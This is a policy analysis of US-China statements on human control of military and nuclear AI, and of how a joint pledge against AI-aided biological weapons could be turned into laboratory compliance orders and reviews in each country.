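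Neither country gave up much by agreeing in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", and three weeks before the meeting the Biden administration had forbidden its national security agencies to use AI to remove that human. China had not made such a promise before, though an American official had publicly invited it to in May 2024. But the Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling its army, so it has little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The selection effect, in which states pledge what they would do anyway, probably explains most of this pledge. China may have held back earlier more because it distrusted American proposals than because it planned to automate a launch.

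Neither government is known to have issued a directive or doctrine to carry out the Lima statement, whereas Nixon's staff sent out written orders on the day he renounced biological weapons. The closest American text is a clause in the annual defence law that Biden signed on 23 December 2024. Under it, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires "positive human actions". But Congress had started work on that law long before Lima, and the clause restated existing policy. The lack of a known Chinese directive is weaker evidence that none was issued, because China publishes very little about how it controls its nuclear forces.

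### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account of what Xi said, is much more general.

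| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same, in nearly identical words |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent, orally) | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

Bessent described the limit in more than one way. He spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major military actions", and later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A limit on any military decision could stop a drone from choosing a target without a person taking part, while a limit only on launching major operations would let a general approve an invasion and leave thousands of later targeting decisions to software. Centrum.cz's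 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike, a question Washington has not answered.

The broad reading would be stricter than recent American policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. China could mean something even looser by "human control". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China defined the weapons it wanted to ban so narrowly that a system fell outside the definition if a human could switch it off.

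Even a strict rule could lose its effect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves a hundred recommended targets in ten minutes is involved in every decision but has an average of six seconds to consider each target.

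It is also unclear how much Xi agreed to. Bessent had a reason to make the conversation sound definite, because he presented the agreement as one of the main achievements of a trip that produced few concrete changes, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump sounded less definite when he spoke to reporters that same Friday. He gave no details and said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which puts the agreement in the future.

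Trump and Xi could have put the point in writing, since they published another text the same day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. Putin had not been part of the conversation about AI, which may explain the omission. Trump and Xi could still have issued a sentence of their own, as Biden and Xi did in Lima.

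However, Xi had already accepted human control of nuclear decisions, and Beijing is not known to have contradicted Bessent. Most likely, the two presidents agreed on a general principle in conversation, and Bessent made it sound more specific than it was.

### What an oral pledge can bind

An oral promise can be legally binding. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that this promise bound Norway. Ihlen had written down what he said, so Norway could hardly deny it. Nobody has published what Xi said in Shenzhen, and an American minister cannot create a duty for China by describing what he believes its president accepted. There is also no sign that either leader meant to take on a legal obligation.

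The statements also put little of either state's reputation at risk, because other governments can lose trust in a state for breaking a promise only if they know roughly what it promised. If a Chinese drone chose its own targets in a war, China could say it had kept its promise of human control over AI because an officer had launched the drone. The United States is slightly more exposed because its Treasury secretary announced the stricter version of the pledge in an interview. An American official who wanted to remove humans from some military decision might have to explain away that statement.

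The Shenzhen agreement could guide the armed forces only through orders, and none are public. Bessent does not command any troops. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. The command does not breach the pledge, since people can supervise drones, but any effect of the agreement should appear in the command's operating rules. Legislation could bind the Pentagon more than an interview could. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill on human responsibility for military AI in June, but Congress had not passed it by late November.

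Compliance would be difficult to verify even if both governments published a precise rule. A software setting can determine whether a weapon waits for a person's approval, and a drone looks the same from outside with the setting on or off.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports its claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, published the next day, uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement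 is trivial, but it shows that one government's account of what both accepted may be unreliable.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026), which gives 27 November as the date of the next session. Neither government is known to have announced that the November session took place.

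Bessent wants a channel through which either side can promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments have not explained who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what the recipient of a warning should do. Bessent also hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网).

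A warning channel can be useful without inspectors, because a government that has lost control of a dangerous model may want to assure the other side that no attack is under way. But a government can withhold embarrassing information, as it can in its annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

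Officials who deal with trade run the AI dialogue, while the armed forces hold separate talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November and another in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Shanghai meeting, which overlapped with the summit in Shenzhen, concentrated on unsafe encounters between the two militaries. An agreement on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. If Trump and Xi wanted their officers to follow a rule on AI, these talks would be an obvious place to work out what it means, but there is no public sign that anyone has raised such a rule there.

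### The declaration that both countries declined

In February 2026 governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military AI, after earlier ones in The Hague and Seoul. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The declaration was not legally binding, but neither the United States nor China endorsed it. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits, while China had endorsed only the first.

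Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Delegates also blamed poor relations between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind rivals who ignore them. The United States also has a simpler reason, since Trump has said that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. China usually prefers to discuss military AI at the United Nations, where it has more influence over the text.

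Both governments turned down a written principle of human responsibility nine months before Shenzhen. Their refusal is another reason to doubt that either meant the Shenzhen agreement as a firm limit on its armed forces, though they may have objected to the forum or to the passage on sharing information rather than to the principle.

### Biological weapons

The Lima sentence, the September texts on the dialogue and the published accounts of the Shenzhen conversation do not mention biological weapons. The closest they come is in China's summary of the September talks, which refers to jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI (quoted in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*), a phrase that could cover almost anything.

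In joint discussions of AI and biological weapons, Americans and Chinese have worried about terrorists and other non-state actors. A 2026 expert statement from NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has close ties to the Chinese government, focused on this threat. The statement's signatories could not commit either state. Each government's own planning has a similar focus. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could help "malicious actors" make dangerous pathogens, and recommended tighter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. China's AI safety framework of September 2025 warned that extremists could learn about biological weapons from AI models.

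Neither government is known to have officially promised, jointly or separately, not to use AI in a biological weapons programme of its own. Trump's 2025 proposal to verify the Biological Weapons Convention with AI was meant to catch states that cheat, and set no limit on how states may use AI. Both countries can answer that the convention already forbids such a programme, whatever tools its scientists use. Terrorism is also a much easier subject for diplomats, because neither government has to accept a new limit on itself or suggest that the other might break an existing one.

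## What a pledge against AI-aided biological weapons would change

A pledge by the United States and China not to use AI for biological weapons would repeat a promise both have already made as members of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's Review Conferences decide by consensus, so both governments agreed years ago that Article I applies to all relevant advances in science, and to agents of any origin and method of production.

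In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) describes calls for a new agreement as "disconnected from reality". He saw little interest in formal agreements and thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. He wrote this in August, a few weeks before Washington and Beijing announced their regular dialogue on AI. But he also thinks governments should ask how existing agreements need to be supplemented. A new pledge would have to change something that the convention does not, such as what a laboratory director must do before a project begins.

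AI could help both beginners and experts with biology. FAS (2026) reports that several specialists at an expert meeting worried about language models spreading knowledge to more people, while others worried about design tools that could extend skilled scientists' abilities. The best evidence about beginners is already dated. A laboratory trial in 2025 found that language models did not make beginners more capable, and a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security News Wire summarises, found that the models often gave them wrong advice. Governments already employ experts, so design tools matter more to a state programme than language models do. American researchers have used AI to design new viruses, although these attack only bacteria. Lewis argues that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design, but no easier to deliver and no less likely to infect the attacker. He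 may be too confident, since design tools exist to change how organisms behave.

### Three possible texts

If the two presidents wanted to put a pledge in writing, they could reaffirm the convention, list forbidden uses of AI, or also promise to send orders to their laboratories. The wording in the table is invented.

| Text | Possible wording | What it adds to the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Reaffirmation | "The Biological Weapons Convention applies fully to work done with AI." | A joint public statement of what both already accept |
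| List | "Neither government will use AI to design, alter or select germs or toxins for weapons, or to plan their production or delivery." | Examples of what the ban covers |
| Instruction | The list, plus "Each government will send written orders to this effect to every laboratory that does biological defence work for it." | A duty to act inside each government |

The reaffirmation would be the easiest to agree on, but negotiating even one sentence can take a long time. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, recalls that the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that separate talks with Washington would have put some distance between China and Russia. A sentence on biological weapons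 should be easier because China has long accepted the Biological Weapons Convention. It would also accomplish less, since no government is known to claim that AI-aided biological weapons are legal. If no member objected, the convention's members could adopt the same sentence at their 2027 Review Conference, which would give it more authority.

As worded above, the list is no stricter than the reaffirmation. It forbids designing germs "for weapons", which depends on purpose, just as Article I does, so a government that calls its work defensive escapes both. A list would restrict more if it banned certain activities whatever their purpose, and there is a precedent for this among experts. In a joint statement in February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association reaffirmed their shared view, which has no exception for defence, that nobody should ever create mirror life,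 meaning organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones.

Governments would find such a rule much harder to accept for ordinary germs, because vaccine developers also need to know how a germ might change. The American and Chinese armed forces would both want an exemption, and if it were broad, whether work is allowed would again depend on its purpose.

States can also read a list as allowing anything missing from it. China once defended its missile sales by saying that the missiles' range was just below the limit, and Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. The drafters could reduce the problem by saying that the listed uses are only examples and that Article I still covers everything else.

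### Design work between research and development

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but not research, and the convention defines neither term. The ban may not cover design work with AI, which produces a file without anyone growing anything. Article I refers to agents and toxins, not descriptions of them.

If a government used a model to choose a germ for a bomb, that would surely be development, just as designing an aircraft on a computer is part of developing it. Scientists who train a model on published genetic data to understand disease, by contrast, are doing research that the convention allows. The difficult case is a team that asks a model how an enemy might defeat a vaccine and keeps the most worrying answers, but makes none of the germs they describe. The team could be preparing a better vaccine or taking the first step towards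 a weapon, and its files would look the same in either case.

The gap existed before AI, but it used to matter less. Soviet scientists needed years of experiments, with animals and a test site, to get from an idea to a usable weapon, so most of their work was plainly development. If design tools become good enough to do much of this on a computer, a government could get much further before doing anything clearly illegal. It would still have to make and test the weapon, because a design is only a prediction of how the weapon would perform.

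The reaffirmation would not close this gap, because applying Article I to AI leaves "development" undefined. The list could help by forbidding design for weapons "whether or not anyone makes the agent". The convention's members made a similar clarification in 1996, when they agreed that releasing harmful pathogens in open-air experiments without a protective or peaceful justification was inconsistent with Article I, which doesn't mention experiments. That statement settled that the ban could apply to such experiments, but it left each government to judge whether its own were justified.

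### Where an American order would go

Only the instruction would require anyone in a laboratory to do something new. It is easier to trace through the American government than through China's because the Pentagon publishes its rules for compliance review, the internal check on whether a planned project fits American arms control commitments.

The current publicly known rules are in the Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020). Before starting any research or test that "reasonably raises an issue" of compliance, the head of the military service or agency responsible must get clearance from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Anyone unsure whether a project needs clearance must ask. The request goes to a compliance review group with members from the Pentagon's policy office, its legal office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.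 The group's chair sends the under secretary a recommendation, with the reasoning and any separate views from the parts of the Pentagon involved.

Review groups were already part of this system in the Department of Defense's *DODD 2060.1* (2001), which came out eight months before the *New York Times* revealed the three secret biodefence projects. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI16-601* takes 57 pages to apply the current rules to one service. These are the orders and reviews we would expect from the guidance channel, and they apply whether or not diplomats are meeting.

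The Pentagon's directive doesn't mention the BWC or AI, but it applies to all the country's arms control agreements, so reviewers can already examine an AI-aided biological project under it. It is less clear that the directive would cover a new pledge. It refers to American "obligations" under "arms control agreements" and doesn't define the second term. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably conclude that an unsigned statement by two presidents is neither an obligation nor an arms control agreement. The reaffirmation and the list might then have no effect on the reviewers, while an instruction would become a presidential order they had to follow.

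An order could also correct the present rules' reliance on the judgement of the people who want to do the work. Scientists who see their project as plainly defensive may honestly think it raises no issue, and then nobody outside their organisation considers it. The order could require review of any use of AI to design a germ or toxin more harmful than the original. Most AI work in biology, such as designing vaccines and antibodies, would not need review.

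Other weaknesses would remain. The under secretary who clears projects also oversees the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programmes, so has an interest in their success. The directive doesn't require anyone from outside the Pentagon to join a review. The most secret projects, known as special access programmes, must still be reviewed, but fewer people see them. They go first to their own review board, whose chair then consults the compliance group.

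The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research that might transform warfare, is part of the Pentagon and must follow the directive. It has no laboratories of its own and relies on universities and companies. University biologists are unlikely to have read a Pentagon directive, so an order would need to appear in DARPA's contracts.

The large national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, belong to the Department of Energy. The Pentagon's rules presumably cover the work they do for the Pentagon but not their other biological research. The Department of Homeland Security has also run threat studies, in which scientists examine what an attacker could do to help prepare defences. In 2004 an official from its new biodefence centre at Fort Detrick listed planned tasks that included growing, modifying, packaging and dispersing dangerous agents.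 Critics, including James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, thought some of this could amount to developing weapons under another name. Homeland Security set up its own compliance reviews.

Since no single department controls all this work, the order would have to come from the president. The White House already has a policy on risky biology that could implement part of the order. The policy, issued in July 2026, assigns a new oversight body to review how scientists use AI but doesn't prohibit funding for research that uses it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). It would be sensible for the order and the policy to use the same definitions, so that a laboratory with civilian and military sponsors doesn't have to work out which rule applies.

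### Where a Chinese order would go

The main institutions on the Chinese side are well known, but their review procedures are not. An order would come from the Central Military Commission, which writes the armed forces' biosecurity rules. The Academy of Military Medical Sciences, whose scientists helped to develop vaccines against Ebola and Covid-19, is the army's main centre for biological defence. Since a reorganisation in 2017 it has belonged to the Academy of Military Sciences, which reports to the commission.

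American officials suspect that some Chinese military biology is not defensive. The State Department has raised concerns in its compliance reports about toxin research at military medical institutes, and in 2021 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. A 2017 textbook from China's National Defense University discussed biology as a future area of warfare. This evidence doesn't prove that China has a biological weapons programme, because toxin research has medical uses and officers in many countries write about weapons that their governments don't intend to build.

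The rest is inference from how the Chinese army works. An order from the commission would probably pass through the Academy of Military Sciences to the medical academy, and then to the commanders and Communist Party committees of individual institutes. An institute director would take it very seriously, perhaps more seriously than an American director would take a memorandum from Washington. But no published Chinese document describes anything like the Pentagon's compliance review group, though China may have a secret one. Without such a group, the order's effect would depend on what each director counts as defence.

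China's civilian institutes have clearer rules. Article 38 of the Biosecurity Law requires organisations to get approval for, or register, high- or medium-risk biotechnology research. But civilian scientists also work with the army. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2023 that staff of the civilian Wuhan Institute of Virology had worked with military scientists on public health and biosafety.

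It is unclear whether the Biosecurity Law or the commission's separate rules apply when the army pays a civilian institute. A commission order that covered only military institutes might miss these contractors, just as a Pentagon order would miss contractors if DARPA left it out of its contracts. The two governments could address this in the text by extending the instruction to every laboratory that does such work "for" them, as the wording in the table does.

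### A request from a biodefence team

A team at a military laboratory that makes vaccines might want to use an AI design model to predict how an enemy could alter a known germ to get around one of them. The team would work only on a computer at first, but might later ask to make a few of the predicted versions to test the model's predictions. Although the purpose is honest, the first results would be a list of ways to defeat a vaccine.

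| | United States now | United States with the instruction | China now | China with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the study needs review? | The laboratory's superiors, who must ask if in doubt | The order makes review compulsory | The institute's leaders (inferred) | The order makes review compulsory, if the commission copies the American rule (inferred) |
| Who approves it? | The under secretary, if someone asks | The under secretary | The institute or a higher military body (inferred) | A higher military body (inferred) |
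| Under which rules? | Article I, the federal ban and the Pentagon directive | The same, plus the president's order | Article I, the Biosecurity Law and separate military rules | The same, plus the commission's order (inferred) |

In the United States today, the laboratory's compliance manager could conclude that the computer study raises no issue because its purpose is protective, Article I doesn't mention research, and nobody will make anything. A more cautious manager would decide that there was doubt and ask for clearance. Two laboratories could therefore treat the same request differently without either breaking the rules.

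Under the instruction, both laboratories would have to ask the review group for approval. The group would probably approve the study, as it should, because an army that never considers how a vaccine might fail is badly defended. But it could require the team to explain why it needed a harmful design, limit who could open the files and delete those it no longer needed. The team would need separate approval to make any of the predicted versions.

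The separate approval matters because laboratory work turns a prediction into a dangerous germ. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) urge governments to avoid laboratory tests of an AI model's dangerous predictions when the tests could create something dangerous, and suggest developing safe substitutes where necessary. The endorsers include a biosecurity centre at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They cannot speak for either army, but their agreement suggests such a condition would be acceptable to specialists in both countries.

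In China, a director might give the team the same answer and set the same conditions, but outsiders would not know. They would not see the American review either, though they can read the procedure it is supposed to follow.

### Drift and secret orders

A laboratory can move towards weapons work without anyone deciding to build a weapon. A team finds an interesting result, a sponsor asks for a more realistic test, and a stock made for one study stays in the freezer after it ends. Something like this happened at the CIA, where mid-level employees kept shellfish toxin against the president's orders. AI could make this kind of drift more common, because a study that once needed a laboratory and a large budget may need only a computer and a few weeks.

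A routine check would help, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a country runs ten threat studies a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of going beyond what defence requires. The chance that at least one goes too far is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a review catches half of these cases, the risk for each study falls to 2.5 per cent, and the chance that at least one goes too far falls to about 22 per cent. If AI makes the studies so cheap that the country runs fifty a year, that chance rises to 92 per cent without review and 72 per cent with it. A government would then need to limit the number of studies as well as check them.

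Written orders can reduce drift, because in those cases the leadership wants the pledge to hold and subordinates have forgotten it or prefer not to ask about it. They would do little against a leader's secret order to break the pledge, since an American president can exempt a project from his own instruction and Xi heads the body that would issue the Chinese one. With such an order, internal obstruction in the earlier model would again fall to about zero.

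The instruction might still make a secret order slightly harder to carry out. If every biodefence scientist has received a page explaining which uses of AI need approval, a scientist recruited to an unusual project will know to ask whether its use of AI was approved. Some may refuse to take part, and some may disclose the project. But an official could show them a false approval, and the page probably would not stop a determined government.

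### Comfort, cover and accusations

Some critics will object that the pledge would create false comfort. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that without good verification, states are less afraid to cheat and have more reason to do so before their rivals do. This argument applies best to treaties that require a state to give up something that protects it, but this pledge, like the BWC, would leave each side's defences alone.

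Baker also assumes that governments will recognise when verification is weak. Legislators might be easier to mislead, particularly if a president claimed the pledge had solved the problem. The two governments could guard against this by stating in the pledge that it provides no means of checking compliance.

Lewis suspects that China might negotiate to slow American progress. A badly written list could do this, because American laboratories would stop to ask their lawyers while Chinese ones carried on. The risk is small if the order covers only designs for more harmful germs and toxins. American scientists already face a compliance review for doubtful projects, so the order would add some paperwork and a delay, but no new prohibition. The delay would do more harm in an epidemic, when a few weeks could matter, so the order should allow for urgent approval.

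A cheating state could also use the pledge as cover. When challenged, it could produce its instruction and declare that its laboratories were under strict control. But BWC membership already provides such cover, as Soviet diplomats showed for years. The pledge would add little, especially if other governments asked how the instruction worked and received no answer.

The most serious objection is that the pledge would give each side a new accusation to make. Every year the State Department assesses how well the United States and other countries have kept their arms control "agreements or commitments" (quoted in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New Language in the 2019 report*, 2019). A political pledge could count as a commitment even if Pentagon lawyers decided it was not an agreement. The annual report's section on other countries might then include Chinese laboratories' use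 of AI, and Beijing would respond with its own accusations, as Moscow already does under the BWC.

Evidence of AI use would make these disputes worse. Nearly every advanced biology laboratory will use AI, so an accuser could easily show that a Chinese or American military institute had a design model, but the model's presence would reveal almost nothing about what the institute wanted it for. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* makes the same point about biological tools in general, and warns that suspicion in one area of the US–China rivalry can spread to others. Each side could then take the other's defensive work as a threat and expand its own.

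The AI company Anthropic has already faced this difficulty with its own customers. To judge their intentions, it considered the germs involved, the model's abilities, the user's institution and whether the user had hidden their location, among other things. In one case its model, Claude, supplied information because the user's research was explicitly about weakening a germ, although the work could also have had a harmful use. Anthropic could at least see the conversation, which a foreign government usually could not, particularly if a laboratory ran the model on its own computers.

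The BWC gave Western governments a standard they could use against the Soviet Union. A new pledge might do the same if strong evidence appeared, but governments can already use Article I for that purpose. The list on its own therefore seems the worst of the three texts, because it would add grounds for accusation without requiring anyone to change how laboratories work. The instruction carries the same risk but would also bring some benefit. The two governments would reduce this risk by agreeing to raise doubts privately first, perhaps through their new AI dialogue, though neither could be held to this for long.

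A separate pledge might also weaken the BWC by implying that AI-aided weapons had been legal before. The pledge would also be easier to abandon than the BWC. A member that wants to leave the BWC must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council, and no member has ever done so, while a president can drop a political statement immediately. Opening the text with the reaffirmation would address the legal worry, because any state that withdrew from the pledge would still be bound by the BWC.

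### Publishing the orders

The most useful addition would be to publish the instructions. Each government would have to show which uses of AI needed approval, who gave it and whether the rule covered contractors, but would not have to identify its projects or reveal what its scientists had found. Scientists inside secret programmes would also learn what their government had promised, which the Soviet Union deliberately kept from its own.

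The two sides could then exchange their review procedures and discuss made-up cases like the vaccine study. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that each country share its methods for dealing with a short list of dangers from AI models, including help with biological weapons, and treat these dangers as technical problems. Officials could compare when each side would require approval, without either side admitting wrongdoing. The discussion might show that the two governments meant different things by "defensive", though it would not prove that anyone followed the procedures.

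INHR recommends that each country name an official contact for questions about AI and biology. This would take few resources, and the contact could explain a suspicious publication or purchase before it became a diplomatic dispute. The governments could also report in the BWC's annual declarations, which already cover biodefence programmes, how many AI design studies they had reviewed and how many they had refused. Nobody could check the figures, but a government that reported no reviews year after year while its scientists published papers on AI design would face reasonable questions.

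Visits would provide more assurance but would be harder to arrange. In 2016 Germany invited foreign experts to its armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich to test whether a voluntary visit could build confidence. An American or Chinese laboratory could host a similar visit and explain a past approval to the visitors, with the sensitive parts removed. But the visitors would see only what their hosts chose to show them, as the teams that toured Biopreparat in 1991 found.

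An exchange of procedures would require very little of the United States, because its directive is already on the internet. China would have to disclose more, because its military rules are mostly secret. If Beijing refused to publish even a general order, that would be only weak evidence of cheating, but other governments would have no good reason to assume that any Chinese laboratory had been told to follow the pledge.
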